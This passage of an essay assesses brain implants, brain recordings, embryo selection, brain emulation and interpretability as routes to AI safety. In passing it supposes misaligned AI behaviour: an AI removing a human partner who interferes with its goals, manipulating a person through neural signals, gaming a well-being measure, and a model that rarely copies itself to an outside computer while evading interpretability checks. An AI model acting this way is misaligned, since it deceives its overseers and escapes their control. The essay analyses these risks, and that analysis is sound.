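Ultrasound can also stimulate neurons, which a two-way link would need. Zhang describes a 2025 experiment in which four squirrel monkeys received repeated sessions of up to about 90 minutes, and researchers then found dying neurons at the stimulated sites and in connected regions. Ultrasound imaging uses far lower exposures, so the result is mainly a warning about stimulation. Alex Blania, one of Merge's founders, said the work would "probably take many years" and that much scientific risk remained. If the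 work succeeds, the seven-year doubling time will be the wrong trend to use, but there is no trend yet to replace it.

### Enhanced researchers

Even if one of these devices becomes good enough to offer to healthy people, it will make AI safer only if it improves their thinking, they use that improvement to solve alignment, and they finish before equally enhanced colleagues build dangerous AI.

No implant has yet improved a healthy person's thinking. Existing devices restore functions lost to disease or injury. Moving a cursor by thought would not help a researcher with working hands solve a difficult proof. niplav argues that implants could improve cognition as writing and computers did, by giving people faster access to information and letting them hand over parts of their thinking to machines. The comparison is fair, but writing and computers did not require surgery, and it is unclear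 what an implanted computer would add to one on a desk.

Sumner Norman, another Merge founder, says that restoring a function and augmenting it "live on a continuum", since the same hardware can eventually do both. But a paralysed person has far more to gain from a risky operation than a healthy person does. Musk makes the same point, and would consider augmenting healthy people only once thousands of patients had used the device for years at minimal risk. Before then, he hopes to let some patients communicate faster than other people can. Neuralink has a few dozen participants and has yet to complete its pivotal trial, so it is unlikely to meet that condition before the 2030s.

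A working device would still not favour safety. niplav points out that AI developers could buy the same implants as alignment researchers, which would speed up both kinds of work and leave the gap between them unchanged. The gap could even widen if building AI turned out to be easier to accelerate than aligning it.

niplav offers two replies to the objection. People who can take in more information might recognise the danger sooner, so that greater intelligence would shift some of them from building AI to making it safe. The evidence for this is thin, because many of the people now building the most powerful systems are very intelligent and know the arguments. Alternatively, a company that cared about alignment could gain a long lead in implants and supply them only to safety researchers. This would work if it happened, but the ownership of the leading companies points the other way. Musk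 also founded the AI developer xAI, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs. In OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), the stated reason is that such interfaces will give people a natural way to interact with AI. The announcement does not mention alignment.

The 16 participants in the 2023 workshop saw a similar conflict between usefulness and timing. They sorted the proposals into six groups, including enhancement, emulation and the use of brain signals to reward AI, and ranked them. They rated the approaches most helpful to alignment as the least feasible and slowest to develop. These were quick judgements from a two-hour meeting, but the participants were largely sympathetic to neurotechnology.

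### Would a merger keep people in control?

The proposal to merge people with AI is more ambitious, and its supporters have described it less clearly. In a 2017 essay, Altman argued that a merger was probably humanity's best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Musk's argument for a merger is that people communicate too slowly. If an AI can communicate at terabits per second and a person answers at a few bits per second, he says, "it's like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is to increase how much information can pass between people and AI each second.

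A faster link would let an AI receive a person's wishes sooner and in more detail, and might let the person receive more of the AI's reasoning. But it keeps people in control only if the AI acts on those wishes even when it could do otherwise, and the link does not make it do so. Similarly, a company chair who suspects the chief executive of fraud could install a faster telephone line between them. The line would save time if the executive is honest, but a dishonest executive could use it to tell more lies in the same amount of time.

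niplav makes the argument in a more general form. Anything a person could do to an AI system through an implant, such as giving feedback or inspecting its internal workings, the same person could do more slowly with a keyboard. If none of these activities makes an AI safe at normal speed, doing them faster won't make it much safer. The advantage is also a fixed multiple. An implant that makes human overseers twice as effective loses its benefit as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable, and developers can release a new model every few months, while each new implant needs surgery.

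The person also becomes the slowest part of the pair. A human improves the result while the AI is the weaker partner, but once the AI is better than people at most of a task, waiting for human approval mainly causes delay. A company whose AI waits for a person would then compete against faster companies whose AI does not. niplav adds that an AI with its own aims would have a reason to remove a partner who could interfere with them. A plan for merging therefore has to start with an AI that is already aligned, or at least less single-minded in pursuing its goals, even though the merger was supposed to make it so.

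An AI that can write to a person's brain might be able to take control of that person. People have some natural resistance to manipulation through speech, because they have always lived among others who tried it, but niplav doubts that the brain has any comparable defence against signals sent directly to neurons. A device that only reads from the brain would prevent this, but information would then flow only from the person to the machine.

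Musk's best reply is an analogy with the brain. He says the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, an older set of structures involved in emotion and desire, yet spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. A far more capable AI might serve human wishes in the same way, with people as the "source of will". The analogy shows that a less intelligent system can direct a more intelligent one. But niplav objects that the limbic system and the cortex are not separate agents with different goals. They evolved together in one body, and neither survives without the other. An AI trained in a data centre has no such shared history with people and would keep running if its human partner died.

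Another reply accepts that the advantage is temporary. Doubling human speed might be enough if AI systems were only slightly more capable than their overseers, and the overseers needed to keep control for just a year or two while the systems did alignment research. niplav also suggests that a person connected to an AI could follow its reasoning in real time and notice a bad plan as it formed, or could take over long-term planning while the AI handled short-term steps. These are the most useful versions of the idea, but they need a mature two-way implant by the time AI overtakes people, which current forecasts put well before such an implant will exist. Following an AI's reasoning also requires translating it into human concepts, which is a problem for interpretability rather than neuroscience.

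A reader of niplav's essay proposed connecting human brains to each other instead of to an advanced AI, which avoids the problem of an unaligned AI partner. The group might become more intelligent than any of its members while keeping human values, and it would need AI only for the narrow job of translating between brains. But no two brains store an idea in the same way, and translation would require reading and writing complex thoughts, which nobody can do even within one brain.

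Musk himself concedes that the low bandwidth of speech may be healthy, because compressing a complicated idea into a few words makes people decide what matters most. He expects communication to become much more verbose at higher data rates. That would make it harder to supervise an AI, because supervision is limited by human attention and judgement, and longer messages use up more of both.

### Brain recordings as training data

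The most modest proposal uses an implant or headset only to record brain activity. Developers already train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers. A brain recording could add information that the rating leaves out, such as whether the person found an answer funny, distasteful or doubtful. Few people could report a dozen such reactions at once, but traces of all of them may be present in the brain. Developers might also train a model to predict brain activity along with a person's words, hoping it would learn to reach its answers in a more human way. Devices outside the skull may be enough for this, so it could begin long before any merger of people with machines.

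Someone would first have to work out what the brain signals mean. A model could learn to match patterns of activity to the reactions people report, but it would then learn the errors in those reports too. Recordings are worth having only if they show something the reports don't, and that information is the hardest to check. niplav also doubts that the brain stores what a person ultimately values separately from habits and from things the person wants only as a means to something else.

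Nobody has shown that such data would make an AI safer than a more detailed questionnaire would. A developer could first test the idea cheaply with facial expression, pupil size or heart rate. If those added nothing to ordinary ratings, expensive brain recordings would look less promising.

Better data would not stop an AI from pursuing the measure instead of the goal. One suggestion at the 2023 workshop was to measure the well-being of much of humanity through widely available devices and train AI on the result. An AI trained this way would learn to produce whatever brain activity counts as well-being. Ratings by human judges already have this weakness, and reading the judges' brains directly would give a capable system a more precise target. Still, a brain recording might reveal a doubt that the judge was too polite or hurried to mention, which could make such recordings a useful addition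 to other training methods.

### Genetic enhancement

Some people who want AI development to stop hope that genetics will produce researchers who might later restart it safely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for an international halt, and they see enhancing human intelligence as one of the more hopeful ways to use the time. They believe there would be no second chance after the first serious failure with a superhuman AI, so researchers must be able to tell in advance that a plan will fail, which they doubt present researchers can do.

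Embryo selection is the method closest to use. Couples having IVF often produce several embryos, and a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence test scores. A polygenic score adds up the known effects to predict how the child would do on such tests, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score.

The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and on how good the score is. Only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among the children of one couple. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a score explains a fraction *r*² of the variation in IQ, predictions for one couple's embryos will have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*r*²/2). The best of ten random draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The gain from choosing among ten embryos is therefore:

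*Gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(r²/2)*

| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 5% of variation | Score explains 50% of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 IQ points | 4.2 IQ points |
| 10 | 3.6 IQ points | 11.5 IQ points |
| 100 | 5.9 IQ points | 18.8 IQ points |

The last column matches the estimates in Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which assumed a score that captured all of the simple, additive genetic effects. Real scores are much weaker. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores then available. The *Guardian* reported in October 2024 that a US company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering couples a gain of more than six points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, far more than most couples produce.

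Gains of this size would not produce the researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but they could matter across a population, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the share of people with very high scores. If average IQ rose by 15 points, the share of people above 145 would go from about one in 740 to one in 44.

Larger gains would need repeated selection. Scientists would turn stem cells from a chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again, without waiting for a child to grow up between rounds. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds, each choosing the best of ten embryos, might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but the technique is not ready for human use. Another method is to edit an embryo's DNA directly. He Jiankui did this in China in 2018, changing a single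 gene to try to protect children from HIV, and a court sent him to prison. Editing for intelligence would require hundreds of changes without mistakes.

Nobody knows whether polygenic scores would still predict accurately for people far outside the normal range. The scores are built from people within that range, using variants associated with slightly higher results, and adding hundreds of these variants together assumes that they won't interfere with one another. The scores also predict less well between siblings, because part of what they measure is the family environment, and still less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original sample. Some variants associated with more education are also associated with a higher risk of autism or bipolar disorder.

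Many people also object on ethical grounds. The children cannot consent, the rich would get access first, and the history of eugenics gives good reason to distrust any programme to breed more intelligent people. Supporters answer that parents would choose freely, without state direction, and that parents already select embryos to avoid serious disease. This reply addresses the fear of state control better than the fear of inequality.

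As with implants, a more intelligent generation might simply build AI faster. niplav adds that people far more intelligent than the normal range could be unable to cope with what they understood, or could become "drunk with power". Genetic enhancement has an advantage over a merger here because it would produce human beings with human emotions and upbringings, and societies have long experience of living with people of very different abilities.

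The delay is a harder problem than any of these. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in 2048. Some mathematicians have done original work in their teens, but most people need longer than 20 years to become useful researchers. If a technique already exists, only the lag term in the timing formula, e^(−*aD*), matters. With a lag of 20 years, the chance that enhancement arrives in time is under 2 per cent if AI takes five years on average and 14 per cent if it takes ten. Even Erdil's median date of 2040 gives only 37 per cent. Repeated selection would need perhaps another decade of development before the first child was born, which would reduce that 37 per cent to 23.

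Some proponents want to change the genes of adults to avoid the wait. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a 2023 essay on the online forum LessWrong, proposes sending gene-editing molecules into the brain to alter many variants at once. The molecules would have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons, which is the same delivery problem that Merge Labs faces with its proteins. Many of the variants may also affect the brain mainly while it is developing, in which case changing them at 30 would achieve little. A more speculative idea is to use signalling molecules to restore the patterns of gene activity that help children learn. That would avoid editing, but it depends on those patterns being controlled by a few simple switches, which nobody has found.

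Yudkowsky and Soares can accept a delay of two decades because they would first halt AI development. If development continues, embryo selection would do almost nothing for AI safety, however well it works, because on most current forecasts the children would still be at school when AI surpassed human abilities.

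## Could emulated human brains arrive first, and would they help?

Whole brain emulation would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. It would copy an adult who already has the knowledge and character a safety plan needs, and operators could run as many copies as their computers allowed.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation, which reproduces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, from simulation, which only matches the behaviour. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The difference matters for safety because people would have to trust an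 emulation in situations where nobody had tested it.

To emulate a particular brain, researchers have to scan it to find out which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. They also have to learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time, because without those rules they couldn't use the scan to simulate the brain's activity.

### Scanning a brain

The human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Making a map of the neurons and their connections, called a connectome, requires images that show details of about 15 nanometres, because the finest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. No known method can do that in a living brain, since light cannot reach deep enough and MRI scans are thousands of times too coarse. Researchers therefore have to preserve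 a dead brain with chemicals and cut it up, so they cannot go back for information the scan missed.

The established method for mapping the connections between neurons is electron microscopy. A machine cuts the tissue into slices about 30 nanometres thick, and a microscope images each slice with a beam of electrons. Imaging a mouse brain would take twenty of the best microscopes about four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing within a decade would require about 19,000 microscopes, which can cost millions of dollars each.

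Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can pick out the synapses. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water until everything is about 20 times as wide. They can also add fluorescent labels that show which proteins a synapse contains, whereas electron microscopes show its shape but very little of its chemistry.

Imaging a human brain with the best published version of this method would take about 900,000 microscope-years, longer than with electron microscopy. Other light microscopes already collect images 56 times as fast, though not yet in enough detail. Combining that speed with the better tissue preparation would cut the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, 16,000 such microscopes would cost $4 billion and could finish in a year.

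Nobody has built that combined instrument, so the figure of 16,000 is a target. It also assumes only one round of labelling, and each further round to identify more proteins would add about the same amount of time. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons extrapolates from the cost of mapping a mouse brain and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. His estimate covers more than microscopes, but the 25-fold gap still gives a fair idea of how uncertain the cost is.

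The images would fill at least a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes, which is a noticeable share of the world's data storage. Software then has to follow each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these errors, which is called proofreading. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons) gives a proofreading time of 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron.

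Proofreading has also improved the fastest. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, and the research organisation E11 Bio has found a way to give each neuron its own colour code. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, although nobody has yet used these methods together on a whole mouse brain.

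Mapping every neuron in a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron, so the cost would have to fall 100,000-fold. In the four decades since the first worm connectome, the cost per neuron in small animals has fallen about 165-fold, from $16,500 to $100.

### Learning how neurons change

Neurons change at several speeds. Within milliseconds, a neuron adds up the signals reaching it and either fires or doesn't. Scientists have tested the equations for this step for decades, and the equations work well. Over a few seconds, a busy synapse becomes temporarily stronger or weaker. Over minutes and hours, synapses change strength in ways that last, and over days and weeks new ones form and old ones disappear.

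Scientists understand the brain's slow changes least, but a useful emulation would need them. An emulation with only the rules for fast changes might behave sensibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories. Such an emulation of an alignment researcher could not remember what it had worked out that morning.

Slow changes are hard to study because any image detailed enough to show all the synapses requires dead tissue, so researchers cannot map the same brain before and after it learns something. They can stimulate neurons in a dish and measure the result, but rules that fit those experiments may fail for the natural activity of a whole brain. Lasting changes also depend on chemistry inside the cell that a wiring map does not show, including which genes are active and which proteins the cell is making.

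The rules that govern slow changes in the brain are easily disturbed. Benzodiazepines, a common group of sedatives, impair memory formation, some antidepressants alter emotional reactions, and a bad night's sleep makes it harder to retain what one learned the day before. Fast processing seems sturdier, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore pass a conversation test on its first day but gradually become a different person.

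The cost of learning these rules is the weakest estimate in the field. A laboratory could grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and measure what had changed. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs, or whether either is enough.

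It is also unclear how much detail an emulation needs for each neuron. The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point. More realistic models divide it into compartments, because its branches do some processing of their own, but these models need about 100 times as much computing. A detailed model of one neuron can have 50,000 adjustable parameters. Schons points out that the data often can't determine them all, so several incompatible settings fit the data equally well.

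### What researchers have built so far

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Most neurons recorded at once | What the best models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete for about ten individuals | About 50% | Crawl towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Scanned, proofreading under way | About 80% | Hold position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | About 1% | Feed, groom and walk |
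| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | Reproduce activity in a patch of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Almost none | Run at full size with guessed wiring |

The usual argument against emulation is that nobody has built a convincing digital version of the worm C. elegans, even though its connectome has been available since 1986. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, produced a model that crawls, but signals in it travel only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm cannot sense touch. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also sends signals from the body to the neurons. Its 136 model neurons drive 96 muscles, and the worm zigzags towards a simulated chemical, but it cannot learn.

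Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that helps explain the slow progress. Researchers activated neurons in living worms and measured the effect on other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in all. Signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse. No existing worm model includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

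A purely statistical model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Schons replies that the worm is unusually difficult to record. As it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body makes. This explains the difficulty with the worm well, but it doesn't help the case for human emulation, because recording most of a human brain neuron by neuron is even less feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in any mammal. They propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then apply the result to scans of larger brains. Human emulation depends on whether that works, and Schons calls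 it speculative.

Results from fish and flies give some reason for hope. In a 2024 study, researchers mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one zebrafish larva and built a simple model from the wiring. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish responded to eye position. Another team recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, then scanned its brain. Once that larva's connectome is complete, researchers will be able to compare structure and activity across nearly a whole vertebrate brain for the first time.

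The fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 covers more than 127,000 neurons. When they simulated the taste of sugar, activity spread through the connectome and activated the neurons that control feeding, much as in real flies. They had not tuned each neuron separately, so the wiring alone must determine much of the behaviour. However, most of the simulated neurons were inactive during the test, and the model could not fly, court a mate or learn.

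In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model's 139,255 neurons make the body walk and groom with 91 per cent accuracy, but the simulated fly cannot form a memory. The walking is weaker evidence for the brain model than it looks, because a well-designed virtual body can produce much of the movement itself. NeuroMechFly, another simulated fly, walks and grooms using controllers inspired by biology, without a map of a real fly's neural connections. In September, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (2026) presented a map of a male fly's central nervous system, including the brain and the nerve cord that links it to the legs and wings. Later models can use real wiring for the nerve cord too.

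No mouse model comes close to this. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain holds about 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of them. The US National Institutes of Health is funding an effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be ready to map a whole one by 2033.

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics chips. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of its leader, Jianfeng Feng, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The project was a test of computing and did not produce a copy of Feng. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a newer plan to train a model of the human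 brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether the model will be feasible or useful. Unless such a model reproduces the internal processes that cause the brain's behavior, it will be only a simulation, like a model trained on a person's diary.

### The forecasts and their record

Simulating a human brain has already taken longer than some researchers hoped. Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project in Switzerland set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, said in a 2009 talk that a human brain could follow within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with related goals and about €1 billion over a decade. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project's direction the following year, and it moved towards shared tools and data. The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

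Blue Brain published a model of part of a rat's brain with 4.2 million neurons. The modellers had the computing power well before they had the data. Nobody had mapped more than a tiny piece of rodent brain, so they had to work out most of the wiring from statistical rules.

Schons argues that the situation has changed since 2005, when there was not even a whole-brain model of a worm, because there are now complete insect connectomes. He is right about the wiring, but progress on the rules of long-term change has been much slower. Not knowing those rules could still hold up a project that had mapped every connection.

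He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years if someone invests about $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a large rise in funding might bring the dates forward, but new laboratories take years to staff.

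Suppose the first human emulation arrives in 2048, on his optimistic schedule, and works immediately. If dangerous AI takes five years on average to appear, the chance that it has not appeared by then is about 1 per cent. With an average of ten years, the chance is 11 per cent. Even with Erdil's median date of 2040, the chance is only about a third, and it falls to one in eight if emulation comes 20 years late.

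These odds overstate the chances of a plan that relies on emulating trusted individuals. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Copying one person's memories and personality would be a further step, and he gives no date for it. AI might do much of the remaining research, but in that case powerful AI would already exist when the first emulation ran.

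### What emulations could do for safety

The simplest proposal is to multiply people whom others already trust. An organisation could scan one careful alignment researcher, run a hundred copies, and have them check the work of AI systems around the clock. It could save a copy's state when the copy was rested and restore that state whenever the copy got tired. It could also put the same copy through many staged temptations to see how it behaved, which no employer can do with staff. Salamon's view that emulations are more of a known quantity than AI is strongest for this proposal, because people have always had to judge one another's motives.

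A more ambitious plan is to improve an emulation gradually until it is more capable than any human. If each change were small, the operators could compare the altered copy with the saved original and undo any change that made it crueller or less honest. They would hope to end up with a superintelligence that still had human values because it had started out as a human.

Researchers who want an ordinary AI to share human values could also study an emulation, a working mind that has those values. They could inspect every neuron and repeat an experiment thousands of times from the same starting point. This is the least demanding of the proposals because a generic emulation might be enough.

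### What an emulation would cost to run

Memory is likely to determine the price of running an emulation. The computer has to store the current state of every synapse, which Schons estimates would take one to three petabytes for a human brain (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). Storing what each synapse needs for long-term learning raises the upper figure to about 3.5 petabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. To reach the lower figure with a realistic model, programmers would probably have to leave out many of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a brain would still work properly without them.

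Speed is limited too. A realistic model advances in steps of 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step. With 20,000 chips, the calculations for one step take about 11 microseconds. Running at five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per step, which leaves about 9 for exchanging signals. Ten times human speed would allow only 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculations alone take.

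A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour and runs at between one and five times human speed, the work a human would do in an hour costs $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times as much. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of an AI model that needed 16 chips per copy.

Most of these figures could change a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues mention chips with 288 gigabytes of memory, which would reduce the number needed to between about 3,500 and 12,000. The speed limit depends on the number of chips, because adding more leaves each one with fewer neurons to calculate. The time a message takes to cross the network is a firmer limit, but it only rules out something like a hundred times human speed.

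The hourly price is the weakest of these estimates, because it applies today's prices to a machine that may not exist until the 2040s. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, an hour of emulation priced at $40,000 today would cost about $90 in 2048, which is less than the professional would charge.

Cheap chips could make emulations affordable, but AI systems would run on the same chips. The brain evolved to keep a body alive on a small supply of energy, and an emulation has to reproduce all of it, including the parts that control digestion and balance. An AI designed for a task can leave those parts out. Emulations might therefore still cost far more than AI for the same work.

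Emulations would be worth making mainly where there were too few trustworthy experts or too little time for them to think. Defenders of emulation can argue that cost matters little if a few emulations are needed only for decisions that people would not leave to an AI. But living people can also make those decisions with the help of AI tools, without anyone having to die.

Engineers might be able to reduce the computation needed by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation and running that instead. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10^15 calculations per second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, several hundred times fewer than even an efficient emulation would use. The smaller network might imitate the person's next few seconds of behaviour well, but it would be much harder to show that its beliefs and loyalties would develop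 over a year as the person's would. Engineers would once again have to trust a trained network whose internal causes they had not copied.

### Could anyone trust the copy?

Cheaper chips would not make an emulation more faithful. The operators would need to know that the copy still had the judgement they chose the person for, and not just the voice and memories. A change in character might take months to show. The original would be dead, so they could compare the copy only with records and the recollections of friends and colleagues. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might behave like someone who is always a little drunk, which would make it a poor overseer of dangerous machines.

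Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has ever faced. It would exist without its body, among duplicates of itself, perhaps thinking several times faster than ordinary humans, and with unusual power over the development of AI. Good behaviour in an ordinary life is limited evidence of how anyone would behave in that situation. A hundred copies of one person would also share the same blind spots, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right than agreement among a hundred different people.

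Sceptics add that AI systems may be easier to trust. Developers can examine every number inside an AI, and by the time emulation works they will have put far more effort into testing AI than anyone has put into testing emulations. Defenders reply, with good reason, that this assumes the alignment methods will have worked and no AI has fooled its testers. If alignment has gone badly, a faithful copy of a decent person would be much safer. The sceptics' argument is stronger against an inaccurate copy, whose motives might be neither human nor designed by anyone.

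The staged temptations and saved copies that make an emulation easier to test also raise an ethical problem. If an emulation can suffer, its operators could be deceiving, copying and deleting a person thousands of times. They would need its consent, and it might reasonably withdraw that consent once it learned what the work was like.

Gradual improvement could also change the emulated person in unintended ways. A small dose of a drug can change someone's personality, and making a person far more intelligent would be a much bigger change. Nobody designed the brain, so engineers often couldn't tell what else an alteration had affected. Comparing each new version with the last would catch sudden changes, but a long series of acceptable changes could still add up to a result the original person would have hated. By then the improved copy might be too clever for its examiners to judge. The plan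 also requires everyone else to stop developing more capable ordinary AI while the work goes on, which in practice means an enforced moratorium.

The specimen proposal avoids most of these dangers, because nobody has to give the emulation any power. But even with a complete recording of every neuron, researchers would have to find out which patterns of activity represented something the person cared about, and as niplav observed about brain recordings, the brain may not store values separately from habits. They would also need more than one specimen, since people disagree about what matters.

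Researchers can learn about human values more easily by interviewing living people or using language models, which have already absorbed much of what people have written about right and wrong, than by emulating a brain. An emulation would add most by showing what someone would come to believe after years of reflection, which surveys and diaries can't reveal. But researchers would have to run the emulation for years, and it would have to model the slow changes in a brain correctly.

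Schons first took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He hoped that AI built from human patterns of thought might act more in line with human values. He is now less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly. He gives more importance to emulations' possible uses in neuroscience and mental health research, where they would still be useful if they arrived after AGI.

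## Could a neural network be understood completely before it is too powerful?

Unlike neuroscientists studying a human brain, researchers studying an artificial neural network can record all of its neurons at once, switch any of them off, and rerun the same input as often as they like. But they cannot yet explain why the activity they record leads to the behaviour they see.

### How much understanding would be enough?

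Researchers might understand a network at any of four levels. At the first, they can identify some of its concepts, for example by finding a pattern of activity that appears whenever the text mentions a bridge. At the second, they can trace some computations and show how several concepts combine to produce a particular answer. At the third, they might explain nearly all of the network's behaviour. At the fourth, they could rule out hidden goals by showing that nothing in the network would make it work against its operators, even in untested situations.

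Spotting concepts and tracing computations can reveal a problem, such as activity linked to deception, but cannot show that there is none. A developer who finds no such activity may have looked in the wrong place.

A safety plan could rest on an explanation of nearly all of a model's behaviour alone only if researchers could also show that the unexplained part was too small to hold anything dangerous. Suppose a model behaves well on all but one request in a million, and on that one it copies itself to an outside computer. An explanation that covers 99.9 per cent of requests leaves out 1,000 in every million, and the dangerous one could easily be among them. It is more likely than most to be left out, because researchers usually judge their explanations by average scores, which rare behaviour hardly affects. Ruling out hidden goals would give researchers direct assurance that the unexplained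 part held nothing dangerous.

### Taking a network apart

A neuron in an artificial network is a number the network calculates from other numbers. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it calculates every neuron's value, or activation, layer by layer.

The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to see which inputs activate it strongly. This often worked in early image models, where researchers found, for example, a car detector that responded to wheels below a car's body. But in language models, most neurons responded to many unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons. Researchers call a pattern that represents a recognisable concept a feature.

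A network with only two neurons can show how this works. Suppose it has to represent three concepts: Dallas, violins and tax. Each concept gets a direction, and the three directions are evenly spaced, like clock hands pointing to twelve, four and eight:

- Dallas: (1, 0)
- Violins: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tax: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each concept's two numbers are the activations it produces in the two neurons when it appears alone. A concept's reading, which measures how strongly it is present, is the sum of its two numbers, each multiplied by the matching activation. If the text is only about Dallas, the activations are (1, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for Dallas and −0.5 for each of the others. Ignoring the negative readings leaves only Dallas, which is correct. If the text is about Dallas and violins, each has a reading of 0.5, so both are still detectable but fainter. If all three concepts are present,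 their directions cancel, the activations are (0, 0), and the information is lost.

Superposition therefore works well when most concepts are absent most of the time, as in ordinary text, but it makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron in the example is positive for Dallas and negative for both violins and tax, so it has no single meaning. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions than neurons, with much less overlap between them than in this example.

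Researchers do not know the directions in advance. To find them, they train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

*Loss = (rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of feature strengths)*

The number λ sets the balance between them. The second penalty is necessary because many lists would rebuild the activations equally well. In the example, (1, 0) could mean Dallas at strength 1, or Dallas at strength 3 with violins and tax at strength 2 each, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The penalty is smaller for the first list, which is sparse, meaning most of its strengths are zero.

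The autoencoder finds features but does not name them. Researchers, or more often another AI model, look at the texts that activate each feature and write a description. They can check the description by changing the feature's strength. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

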